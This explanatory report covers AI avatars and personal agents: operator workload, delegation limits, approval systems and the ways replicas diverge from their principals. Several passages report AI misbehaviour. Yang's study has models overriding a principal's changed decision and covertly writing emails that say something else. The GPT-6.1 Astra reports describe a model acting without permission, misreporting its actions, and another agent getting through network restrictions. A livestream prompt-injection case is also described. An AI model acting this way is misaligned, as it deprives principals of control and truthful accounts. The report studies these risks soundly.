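Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people, each with 18 robots available, raced for cash prizes. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they could bounce off them, and 5.1 when they could plan a short route around them. The calculated effort per robot was about the same for all three types, as the formula predicts. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Fan-out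 depends on the task as well as the machine, so a figure from an aquarium may not hold in a shop.

The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The results were much too high, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get past a problem. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably trust real ones less and leave them alone for even shorter periods.

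The example of five avatars works only if they need help one after another, and conversations do not break down on a schedule. Suppose instead that each avatar needs help a fifth of the time, independently of the others. While the operator is helping one, the probability that at least one of the other four also needs help is:

**1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59, or about 59%**

At any moment, there is a 33% chance that none of the five avatars needs help, which would leave the operator with nothing to do, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which would be too much for the operator even before a backlog built up. The average workload would still be exactly one avatar at a time. Real problems may also cluster, since a network fault or a school party can affect every avatar at once.

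*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator switches between robots in sequence and there are no false alarms. Waiting reduces the number further. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) lists three sources of delay: the operator needs time to understand and solve a problem, may be busy with another machine, or may respond slowly to a new situation because of poor awareness of it.

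*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added such delays to a simulation of people supervising drones. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system, where operators dealt only with exceptions, it fell by 36%. Applied to the example, a 36% cut would leave about three avatars and a 67% cut fewer than two. These figures are only rough guides, because supervising drones differs from supervising conversations. But a summary of the dialogue helps only after an operator has noticed the call, so it does not solve the problem of inattention.

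Several of the project's systems give each operator about three avatars. Nifrel had two operators for six robots, and JST describes one person handling reception at offices in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka. JST also describes a system that let one person operate five physical robots at three sites. These were feasibility demonstrations, and the number of avatars per operator does not show how many visitors received help in time.

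### Six pilots in a Tokyo café

At the Avatar Robot Cafe DAWN in Tokyo, disabled people serve customers from home through OriHime robots. These workers, called pilots, normally control one robot each per shift. About six months after the café opened, a pilot tried running two at once after closing time, and management asked researchers to develop the idea. *"I am both here and there": Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes the system the researchers built with six pilots, some of whom used eye gaze or a touchscreen instead of a mouse.

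Each pilot could use four robots to accompany a group of customers through the café. One robot greeted them at the entrance, one assigned them a table, one took their order and chatted, and a larger one brought the drinks. Each pilot kept a table robot for the whole shift and shared the other three. To use a shared robot, a pilot sent a request to whoever was controlling it, and the system switched the connection once that person agreed. The robots did little by themselves. The larger robot could follow lines on the floor to a chosen destination, and buttons triggered ready-made gestures, but the pilots did all the talking.

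The test was a single one-hour shift with 24 customers at six tables. The pilots managed the shift, and customers liked dealing with the same person from the door to the table, but the pilots had difficulty dividing their attention. One was driving the serving robot while talking to her own table through another robot, so she could not answer when a passing customer waved at the serving robot. The customer had no way of knowing why. Another pilot had to keep glancing at the serving robot's screen and could not concentrate on the conversation. Some customers were unsure which of two robots to address. All the pilots arranged the robots' windows close together on their screens, which let them switch between robots by moving their eyes slightly.

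This is good evidence that one person can follow customers through several robots, but it does not show that doing so saves labour, because there were still six pilots for six tables. The fan-out formula suggests this is because a robot that cannot talk without its pilot has almost no neglect time during a conversation, which keeps the fan-out close to one. The study was also small and favourable to the system. The pilots were volunteers with six months to three years of experience, 16 of the 24 customers had been to the café before, and the research team included a pilot and staff from the laboratory that developed the robots.

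### Avatar Land

The Moonshot project showed the public a wider range of avatars at Avatar Land, a 19-day event near Osaka Station in September 2024. ATR announced that 41 avatars were on site. Visitors could try 11 demonstrations, from animated receptionists to remote-controlled guides, and 2,285 visitors filled in a questionnaire. The total number of visitors is unknown, but El Hafi and colleagues think that about ten visitors did not respond for every one who did.

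Of the respondents, 333 had seen the fully autonomous robots that fetched objects for a person in bed. Of these, 39.3% said they were very likely to use such avatars in daily life and 35.4% said they would if the conditions were right, a total of 74.7%. Another 20.8% could not tell, and 2.4% did not want to. When the researchers asked the positive respondents where they would use the avatars, only 47.8% chose daily life, the setting shown in the demonstration.

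El Hafi and colleagues conclude that the main worry was whether the robots would do their tasks reliably. The evidence is weak, since only the eight people who rejected the avatars had to give reasons, and three of them said they could not use the avatars well. The favourable answers show interest in the idea of an avatar that needs no operator, but they are first impressions from people who chose to respond, and the team had prepared the demonstration's key inputs in advance.

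In another demonstration, one operator controlled 15 avatars, and 591 respondents reported taking part. El Hafi and colleagues do not report what these avatars did, how often the operator stepped in or how long visitors waited for help. If each avatar needed 15 seconds of attention at a time, it would have to run safely alone for 210 seconds in between, according to the fan-out formula. An avatar giving a fixed talk could easily do this, but one answering open questions might not.

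### When software changes the operator's words

When an operator takes over, some avatars change the operator's words as well as their voice. Nakano, Kanda and colleagues (2025), in *Cybernetic Avatars and Society*, expect remote workers to be ruder than workers who serve customers in person, much as people are ruder online. They describe two systems that replace the operator's words with more polite ones.

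The first was for security guards in a shopping mall. Software transcribes the operator's speech, and a language model classifies it under one of nine tasks, such as greeting a customer or telling someone not to smoke. The avatar then delivers a polite, ready-made sentence for that task. The researchers trained the classifier on about 40 utterances per task, half of them rude or in broken language. In a test, 23 people with no experience as guards controlled the robot while actors smoked or dropped litter. The software identified the operator's purpose correctly 96% of the time. Average workload, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, was 46 with the system and 63 without it. Ratings of the robot's politeness did not differ significantly, so the participants had apparently stayed polite without help, and the system mainly saved them effort.

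The second system, for a cashier at a simulated burger restaurant, estimates from operators' utterances whether they are speaking appropriately. It replaces the words of those who score badly and lets the others speak freely. In role-plays with 21 pairs of participants, it sorted the operators correctly 94% of the time. Customers were more satisfied with the poor operators when the system was on, and their ratings of the good operators did not change significantly.

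Control in these systems is divided among the operator, the developers and the software. The operator decides to tell a smoker to stop, but the developers have chosen the sentence and the short list of messages an operator can convey. The software then selects which message applies. In the cashier system, it also determines whether the operator may speak freely. An operator cannot say something sensible that is not on the list, and conversations sometimes faltered for this reason. The cashier software also misclassified about one utterance in eleven, so the customer could hear something the operator did not mean.

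Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can increase an employer's control over workers and limit their freedom to express themselves. The operator could regain some control by checking each replacement and cancelling any that are wrong, but this would lengthen the pause before every reply. Without that check, the operator is closer to choosing from a menu than to speaking through the avatar, and may have good reason to object if a customer complains about the words.

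The customer also can't easily tell who is speaking. In their proposed guidelines, Nakano and colleagues recommend telling people when AI is operating an avatar. A visible sign on the avatar could do this, but it would also reveal the switch between software and operator that the voice conversion is meant to hide. When researchers surveyed people in Japan, the United States and Spain, one of the most common concerns in all three countries was that avatars could be used to conceal a person's absence, according to JST's *Avatar Social Ethics Design*.

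## How much authority to delegate, and how to limit it

Nobody watches a personal agent that keeps working overnight, so its principal has to rely on limits set in advance. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and xAI's Grok Bot all work this way. None of them imitates its user, but a replica with access to its principal's email and bank card would need the same limits.

### Access and budgets

The simplest limit, which engineers call *least privilege*, is to withhold any access that a task doesn't require. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose which apps Muse connects to and can let it read their email without letting it send any. Wu and colleagues list least privilege among the controls that should constrain an avatar "even when the model is wrong".

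Permissions can also expire. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes Muse's permissions as time-limited. Expiry helps because people forget what they have allowed. Someone who lets an agent read their messages to plan a wedding probably doesn't want it still reading them a year later.

Muse can only propose an action, and a separate system called Sentinel enforces the permissions by allowing the action, blocking it or sending it to the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before dots act. A separate check is useful because an agent may not keep to its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam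 Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

A checker can fail too. Meta describes Sentinel as an agent itself, and Grok Bot's checker, Auto Review, also relies on an AI model. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, xAI advises users to combine Auto Review with tight limits on access. Limiting access is hard because all of a user's Grok Bots share one cloud computer, with the same files and signed-in websites. A Bot created for shopping may therefore be able to reach the accounts used by a Bot created for work, and xAI warns users not to rely on separate Bots to keep those accounts apart.

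A spending limit restricts the size of a mistake. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an investor tells an avatar to buy shares, but the market moves and the purchase would now push the portfolio past a limit the investor chose. The avatar should pause the order and ask the investor whether to proceed.

Principals need to be exact about what a spending limit means. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that a $100 budget for a coffee maker does not authorise a dot to buy one. A limit on each purchase also does not cap the total. Twenty purchases of $95 would each pass a $100 limit but together cost $1,900.

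### Approval before acts that are hard to undo

All three products let the agent do preparatory work freely and ask for approval at some later point. Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself, but starts the refund request only after the user approves. Unlike the check, which can stay private, the request commits the user to something with a third party.

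xAI describes the mechanism in the most detail. Auto Review examines each action that a Grok Bot is about to take, and most actions then run without a question. Otherwise the Bot shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, and the user can usually choose between "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" also saves a rule that lets similar actions run in future, so a hurried tap can create a standing permission.

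Users can write their own rules in plain words and set each one to "Ask first" or "Allow automatically". If an action matches rules of both kinds, the Bot asks. This is sensible because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted act. A user can have only 20 rules of each kind, and if there are already 20 "Allow" rules, choosing "Always allow" replaces the oldest. If the user switches Auto Review off, the Bot ignores all custom rules and runs actions unchecked.

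Auto Review counts only the user's own messages as requests, not text in an email or on a web page. This guards against *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read.

Payments are a weak point. If a user saves a card in Grok Bot's vault, the Bot can pay with it without asking each time, and xAI tells people who want to approve every payment not to save the card. Some users will probably save a card for convenience without realising that this extends the agent's authority. Dots have a similar gap. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require approval and a biometric check, but Tom's Guide notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details that the user has saved on a shop's own website. It recommends one spending rule for all payment methods.

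Approval protects the principal only if they read what they are approving. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, and that Anthropic calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the percentage alone does not prove carelessness. But people who have approved many harmless requests may well not read the next one closely. Adding approval steps can therefore reduce protection, and an agent that asks about everything may be no safer than one that asks only about payments, deletions and messages to other people.

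### Escalation and silence

An agent requests approval for a specific act it proposes. When it escalates, it may have no proposal, only a decision that it cannot or should not make. Wu and colleagues suggest that avatars arranging a meeting between two people exchange acceptable times and return to their users if no time suits both. Avatars can easily tell that they have found no shared time, but it is harder for them to tell that they have misunderstood someone.

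The principal may also be asleep when a request for approval arrives. Grok Bot's approval card has no time limit if the work began with a chat message. If a scheduled routine or an incoming message started the work, the card expires after 30 minutes and the Bot does not act. After a denial, the Bot won't try the action or ask about it again until the user sends another message.

Doing nothing is a safe default for a purchase, but not for every task. If an agent asks at 11 p.m. whether to pay a bill due at midnight, and the request expires unanswered at 11:30, the bill goes unpaid and the principal is charged a late fee. For tasks with a deadline, the principal needs to say beforehand what the agent should do if they don't reply.

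### Records, reversal and withdrawal

Muse shows its user everything it has done and plans to do. The plans are more useful for preventing harm because the user can still stop them. The record of past actions can help the user find a mistake, but checking a long log takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

After the user finds a mistake, software can sometimes restore an earlier state, which is called *rollback*. This works well for a file or a calendar, but it can't undo an email that somebody has read. xAI reminds users that approval controls a proposed action and cannot reverse finished work. Some mistaken purchases can be reversed even when the software can't undo them by itself. Muse, for example, pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Wu and colleagues propose insurance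 to cover part of the remaining losses.

*Revocation* means withdrawing an agent's authority. Muse's users can change its access or disconnect a service whenever they want. With Grok Bot, deleting the Bot is not enough, because its files and signed-in websites stay on the shared computer, where the user's other Bots can reach them. To remove access completely, the user must also stop related routines, sign out of websites, uninstall connections and cancel the authorisation at each outside service. Even then, revocation does not undo what the agent has already done, so a hotel booking it made would still stand.

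### From helping to deciding

Wu and colleagues combine these instruments into four levels of delegation, which differ in who carries out the work and who makes the decisions.

| Level | The avatar | The human |
|---|---|---|
| L0, human-for-the-loop | Automates fragments of a task | Does the rest and makes the decisions |
| L1, human-in-the-loop | Carries out longer sequences of work | Steers the key decisions and checks results |
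| L2, human-on-the-loop | Makes routine decisions and coordinates the work | Intervenes at a few chosen checkpoints |
| L3, human-out-of-the-loop | Does and decides everything in a delegated domain | Audits afterwards, settles disputes and changes the rules |

The same avatar could run its principal's calendar at L3 and handle their savings at L1, and the principal can revoke the delegation at any level. Wu and colleagues place Muse, dots and Grok Bot between L1 and L2.

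At L3, a person sees a bad decision only after the avatar has acted on it. That may be fine for rearranging meetings, but for irreversible actions, L3 makes sense only if the avatar is extremely reliable or its limits exclude the worst outcomes. Wu and colleagues call for much stronger assurance at this level but do not specify how low an avatar's error rate would have to be.

### A score for supervision

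An avatar that completes a task but needs constant checking may save its principal nothing. To measure this, Wu and colleagues propose an Agentic Oversight Index (AOI), which subtracts a penalty for human supervision from the value of the avatar's work:

**AOI = U − λP, where U = tanh((V − C) / s)**

V is the value of the work to the user, and C is the cost of running the avatar, such as computing. The reference scale *s* adjusts for the type of task. Tanh compresses any number to between −1 and 1, so U approaches 1 for very valuable work and −1 for very harmful work.

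P is the effort a person spends using and supervising the avatar, divided by the effort of doing the task without one. It combines how often the person intervenes, how long they supervise, how hard their decisions are and how much auditing they do. The weight λ sets how much this effort counts.

Suppose V = 8, C = 2 and s = 6. Then U = tanh(1), or about 0.76. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose for simplicity that effort is only time and the task takes an hour by hand. If the user spends 18 minutes on supervision, P is 0.3 and the AOI is 0.76 − 0.15 = 0.61. If the user spends 72 minutes, P is 1.2 and the AOI falls to 0.16.

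The second score is still positive, although the avatar took up 12 more minutes of its user's time than doing the task by hand would have. A positive AOI therefore does not mean that delegating was worthwhile. The score should be compared with that of a person working alone. If that person produces the same value with no running costs, U is tanh(8/6), or 0.87, P is 1 and the score is 0.37. By that standard, only the first avatar is worth using.

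A more serious problem is that the index barely distinguishes a bad result from a catastrophic one, because U cannot fall below −1. With the same C and *s*, a result worth −10 gives a U of −0.96, and a result worth −1,000 gives −1.00. The second is a hundred times worse, but the difference in the index is equivalent to about four extra minutes of supervision on the one-hour task. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave P no upper limit, so that an avatar that creates an enormous workload looks worse than one that creates a large workload. The same reasoning applies to harm, but their formula limits how far harm can lower U.

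How much this matters depends on how evaluators combine results from many tasks. If they average V over all the tasks before applying tanh, which seems the more natural reading of the formula, one enormous loss can pull the average down. If they calculate U for each task and then average, a catastrophe in one task out of a thousand lowers the index in this example by less than 0.002. Removing a short daily check could easily raise the index by more than that, even if the check had been preventing the catastrophe. An evaluator could avoid the problem by first setting a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, then using the index only to compare avatars that stay within that limit.

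### The economics of a limit

Economists' research on delegation between people is much older than research on delegation to software. *Delegation to Virtual Agents in Critical Scenarios* (Sun, 2023) summarises agency theory, which holds that delegation is difficult when the principal cannot easily verify what the agent is doing, or when the two have different goals or attitudes to risk. The usual remedy is a contract that pays the agent either for doing the work or for its results. Payment does not motivate a software agent, so its principal has to restrict its choices instead.

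The standard model of such restrictions goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. It assumes that the principal cannot pay for results and can decide only which actions to permit. Suppose an avatar is choosing how much to spend on a business trip. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $1,000. The avatar can observe θ, but it is biased toward comfortable hotels and would spend θ + *b*, where *b* is a fixed positive amount. If it spends *a*, the principal's loss is the squared error, (*a* − θ)², so large errors count disproportionately.

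A principal who keeps control does not know θ, and the best they can do is spend 0.5 every time. The average loss is then:

**∫₀¹ (0.5 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083**

With full delegation, the avatar always spends θ + *b* and the loss is always *b*². Delegation is therefore better when *b*² is less than 1/12, or when *b* is below about 0.29. A principal can rationally delegate to an avatar with somewhat different preferences, because the avatar's information reduces the loss by more than its bias increases it.

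The principal can do better still by capping the avatar's spending at 1 − b. When the right amount is below 1 − 2b, the cap has no effect and the loss is b² as before. Above that point, the avatar spends exactly 1 − b. Its error then ranges from *b* too much to *b* too little, which gives an average squared error of b²/3. This happens with probability 2b, so the total is:

**b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³**

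With b = 0.2, the three rules compare as follows. The last column is the square root of the loss, converted into dollars.

| Rule | Average loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control and always spend $500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Delegate without a limit | 0.040 | $200 |
| Delegate with a cap of $800 | 0.029 | $171 |

If the avatar spends the full $800, the right amount must have been between $600 and $1,000, a range that averages $800. The cap is therefore the best guess the principal could have made in those cases. As the bias grows, the best cap falls. At b = 0.5 it is $500 and the avatar always spends all of it, so delegating gives the same result as keeping control. Later economists, including Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, worked out more generally when a simple limit like this is the best rule.

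The model assumes the principal knows the bias. If software reliably overspent by $200, its principal might tell it to spend $200 less, whereas an employee who wanted a better hotel could find a way around that instruction. In practice, the principal is unlikely to know the figure. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, so it still averages 0.2. The average loss from unlimited delegation doubles to 0.080, almost as bad as keeping control. With the $800 cap, the average loss is about 0.045, and the best cap is now tighter, at roughly $720. Uncertainty about an avatar's preferences is therefore a reason for stricter limits, even if the avatar is right on average.

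The assumption that the avatar knows the right action is at least as doubtful, because replicas often fail to predict their principals' choices. A random error would add its variance to the loss from full delegation. With b = 0.2, keeping control becomes the better choice once the typical random error reaches about $208.

The model does not account for rare disasters either. It represents errors only as a single quantity being somewhat too high or too low, whereas a real agent might pay a fraudster or book a trip to the wrong country. A cap on the amount would limit the loss to fraud but would not prevent the wrong booking. The model also counts only the principal's losses. If an avatar cancels a haircut an hour beforehand, its principal may lose nothing while the hairdresser loses an hour's income. Unlike the AOI, the model ignores the demands on the principal's attention, so it cannot be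 used to determine how often an avatar should stop and ask.

### What people want to approve

Research that Sun reviews found that people generally prefer to make decisions themselves, even when they expect to lose more by doing so, but may hand a decision over to avoid blame for a bad result. In Sun's own studies of on-screen agents, the agent's performance influenced delegation more than humanlike qualities such as rapport did, though the rapport experiment had only 15 participants. In a survey of 80 people, the amount of useful information the agent provided mattered most early on.

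In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied delegation by giving 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
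|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline among mixed files | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Only the email stands out, as OpenClaw sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when they described what had been confusing or risky. The researchers had considered the graded assignment the task with the highest stakes, but there the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. The students evidently wanted more control when the agent's action affected another person and could not be undone, rather than whenever the stakes were high.

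Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*. The person regrets that the agent acted without asking, even though it did the work competently. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. On this view, an instruction to "write and send an email" authorises the agent to draft it, but the agent may send it only after the user has seen the exact wording. Grok Bot instead sends emails requested in chat as soon as Auto Review allows them. Only emails from routines and other background work always wait as drafts until the user presses "Send".

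Smaller surprises also bothered the students. Eight had not expected the agent to save a schedule file in their folder, although the schedule was useful. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

The study is small, and its participants know more about computers than most people. The email task also differed from the others in several ways, so the results don't show whether irreversibility or the presence of a recipient mattered more. The students rated the email as the least successful result, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of their lower trust may reflect a weaker email. Their wish to approve the email is harder to explain this way, because it was far stronger than for any other task.

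### When an agent relies on who its principal used to be

A preview would not necessarily have protected them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when people change their minds and an assistant holds on to what it learned about them earlier. The long memory that helps an avatar act like its principal can also lead it to resist a new decision.

Yang first tested six language models. Each spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back. The models produced the message in 197 of 270 runs, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test complied all 130 times, so that conversation seems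 to have caused the resistance.

In a second scenario, a company founder decided during the conversation not to go public and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they appeared to comply but wrote an email announcing something else, such as a delay. The test used only one version of the conversation per model, and newer models may behave differently.

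Yang ran an experiment with 360 Americans to find out what people do with such a message. They invested a fictional $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After the main investor pulled out, the participants decided to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were all scripted and differed between six groups.

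When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 53 of 60 participants (88%) sent it. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, with no notice of the change. The full text appeared in the chat, and participants could approve it, hold it or ask for changes. Forty-five of 60 (75%) sent the suspension letter, seven sent a letter that cancelled the investment, and eight sent nothing.

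Not all of the 45 people who sent a suspension letter were deceived. Afterwards, 34 said they now wanted to suspend the investment, and Yang cannot tell whether they changed their minds before or after sending the letter. Even in the group with the obedient assistant, 43% ended up preferring suspension. The clearest failures involved the other 11 people, 18% of the group, who sent a suspension letter and then said they wanted to cancel. Participants also rated this assistant no more likely than the obedient one to question their decision. The money was imaginary and participants could not edit the letter, so people might read a real one more carefully. Still, this experiment included the approval step that the students in the OpenClaw study asked for, and most people approved a letter that did not do what they had requested.

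Asking first also has a drawback. In one group, the assistant asked whether participants wanted its opinion before going ahead. Every letter this group sent was a true cancellation, but only 61% of participants sent one. Part of the drop may come from the extra step, because the assistant's first reply contained no draft. Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for important decisions and point out any significant departure from an instruction separately from the document itself. An approval card with the text "this letter suspends the investment; you asked to cancel it" would be much harder to miss than a changed sentence in the letter.

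However, an older instruction should sometimes take precedence over a newer one, because a standing limit is useless if any later request cancels it. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had set this limit deliberately, whereas the models in the experiments inferred one from a conversation. It is safer to keep deliberate limits separate from inferred ones. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* advises users to put safety boundaries in approval rules, which they can read, edit and delete, rather than rely on a Bot's memory alone.

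## How a replica can stop acting as its principal wants

Limits that a principal sets in advance work best if the replica, the principal and the company running the software change little. CarynAI, a chatbot copy of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, lasted less than eight months. Marjorie launched it in May 2023 with a start-up called Forever Voices. The developers combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with OpenAI's GPT-4, and fans paid $1 a minute to talk to a "virtual girlfriend" with her voice. Sternlicht (2023), in *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users*, reported revenue of $71,610 from the first week of testing. Marjorie had expected the bot to treat fans much as she would. She ended the project in early 2024 because she felt she no longer controlled it, according to The Conversation, a news site written by academics.

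### Drift

A replica can stop acting as its principal wants because the principal has changed. People change jobs, fall out with friends or become more careful with money, while a replica built from old records goes on choosing as they used to. Suppose a replica matches its principal on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and each year the principal changes their mind on 5% of the decisions it matches and 5% of those it doesn't. Agreement falls to 86% after one year, 82% after two and 79% after three. A principal who tested the replica carefully at the start gets no warning, because the replica has not changed.

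The remedy is to test the replica again on new decisions, with the principal writing down their own choice before seeing the replica's. A short test can mislead, though. In 20 decisions, a replica that agrees with the principal 90% of the time makes two mistakes on average, and one that agrees 80% of the time makes four. But the better replica will still make four or more in about 13% of such tests, so the principal could easily see drift where there is none or dismiss real drift as chance. Newer records also help, but only if the replica acts on them. In Yang's experiments, the models often followed the principal's old decision although they had been given the new one.

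A replica may also drift because it learns from the people it talks to. NewsNation's *Users distraught after AI girlfriend service goes offline* reports that CarynAI was not originally an adult service, but users quickly turned to sexual conversation and the bot became increasingly erotic. The Conversation explains that companies store what people write to such replicas and feed it back into their models. Marjorie's manager told Sternlicht that 8,000 users had each paid for upwards of ten minutes within 48 hours, which adds up to at least 1,300 hours of conversation, compared with the 2,000 hours of video used to build the replica.

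Still, CarynAI may not have learned anything from its users. Its sexual language already surprised Marjorie and her developers in mid-May, which is early for retraining to have had much effect. A language model also adapts to the current conversation, so an influx of users who wanted sexual talk would have made the bot more erotic on average even if the model stayed the same.

Developers can prevent this kind of learning by storing a replica's information about its contacts separately from its information about its principal. The replica could then remember that a customer prefers email without treating the customer's opinions as the principal's. Stopping all learning would be simpler, but the replica could then no longer keep up with changes in its principal.

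### Pressure from the people it talks to

A third party can persuade a replica to act against its principal's wishes even if the replica learns nothing from them. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and Chen thought this was why simulated customers were too slow to refuse a sale. The third party is also present for the whole conversation, while the principal is usually absent.

CarynAI's users confided in it and became sexually aggressive, and the bot played along and also started sexual conversations itself. Marjorie found many of the chat logs too frightening to talk about. She and Forever Voices said the sexual language had surprised them, but Sternlicht was unsure whether to believe them, because sexual conversation was an obvious attraction for many users. The price may have mattered too, because a bot that ended ugly conversations would have earned less per customer. Marjorie's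 personal wishes for the replica may have differed from what earned the most money, and a developer can't make a replica follow both when they conflict.

Marjorie then sold the rights to use her digital version to another start-up, BanterAI, whose CarynAI was meant to be friendly rather than romantic. Users became aggressive again, and she said the bot still joined in when they wanted to act out dark fantasies. Changing the replica's personality had evidently not made it much better at refusing such requests.

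Epic Games had more success with a talking Darth Vader, which it added to the video game *Fortnite* in May 2025. The character replicated the voice, but not the opinions, of James Earl Jones, the actor who had played him and died in 2024. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated the replies, and Epic added instructions and filters to block harmful ones. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes how a player swore at Vader on the first day and he swore back. In another clip, he appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic explained that he had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens", and it blocked both responses.

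Epic told reporters that it issued a fix for the swearing within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. It could react that quickly partly because players were posting online what they had provoked Vader into saying, whereas CarynAI's conversations were private and someone had to read the logs. But each fix dealt with something Vader had already said, and players kept looking for other ways to provoke him.

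Epic also makes Vader leave a player's team if the player repeatedly tries to make him break the rules, and the player cannot recruit him again in that session. This measure does not require anyone to predict the exact words. A personal replica could likewise end the conversation and refer the matter to its principal. This would work only if the software detected the pressure, and a company that charges by the minute would have a financial reason not to use the measure.

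### Hijacking

Hijacking a replica may take only one message, while provoking it may take a long conversation. Chinese shops use AI avatars to sell goods on live video around the clock, and the avatars answer viewers' comments in real time. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* describes an avatar used by the printer company Brother and modelled on one of its human sales representatives. The company that built the avatar sometimes has a human host the stream for a few hours before the avatar takes over.

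Around June 2025, several sales avatars on Chinese shopping sites followed commands that viewers had typed as comments. One avatar, while selling spa packages, read out a comment written to look like a developer's instruction to act like a cat. It meowed for 46 seconds and then went back to its script.

In prompt injection, a replica follows instructions planted in a stranger's message. This is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which has authority. A sales avatar cannot ignore comments, because its job is to answer them. A personal agent that reads email has the same problem, and the instruction may be hidden in a message its principal never opens.

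The meowing was harmless and obvious. If the same avatar could change prices, a viewer might use a comment to get a discount that nobody noticed for weeks. The sums can be large. For example, an AI version of the influencer Luo Yonghao sold about $7.7 million worth of goods in six hours, according to Baidu, which hosted the broadcast. Filters can catch familiar tricks, but least privilege, which means giving the avatar only the access it needs, is safer because a comment cannot make the avatar change prices if it has no access to them.

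### A model that goes too far

A replica can overstep without any outsider's influence if its underlying model is too persistent in trying to finish a task. This was one reason OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on difficult work. But in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

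The two aims conflict because an obstacle can have different causes. If an agent booking a trip cannot open its principal's savings account, the cause may be a technical fault that it should work around, or the principal may have locked the account to keep the agent out. A model that has learned to persist is more likely to treat the lock as a fault.

The Astra case is evidence of a risk in the underlying models, since Astra was not a replica and never reached the public. However, most principals depend on a model that another company develops. When that company replaces the model, a replica may act differently even if its memories, voice and instructions stay the same. The principal should therefore retest the replica after each change of model, as they would after a change in their own life.

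NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. This makes correction harder, since the easiest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. A bank statement, the folder of sent emails or a log from separate software is better evidence. If these records show that the agent has gone too far, the principal can take away its access. OpenAI went further when another of its agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. It stopped the training run and temporarily halted similar work, which it could do because it controlled the systems involved.

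### Copies

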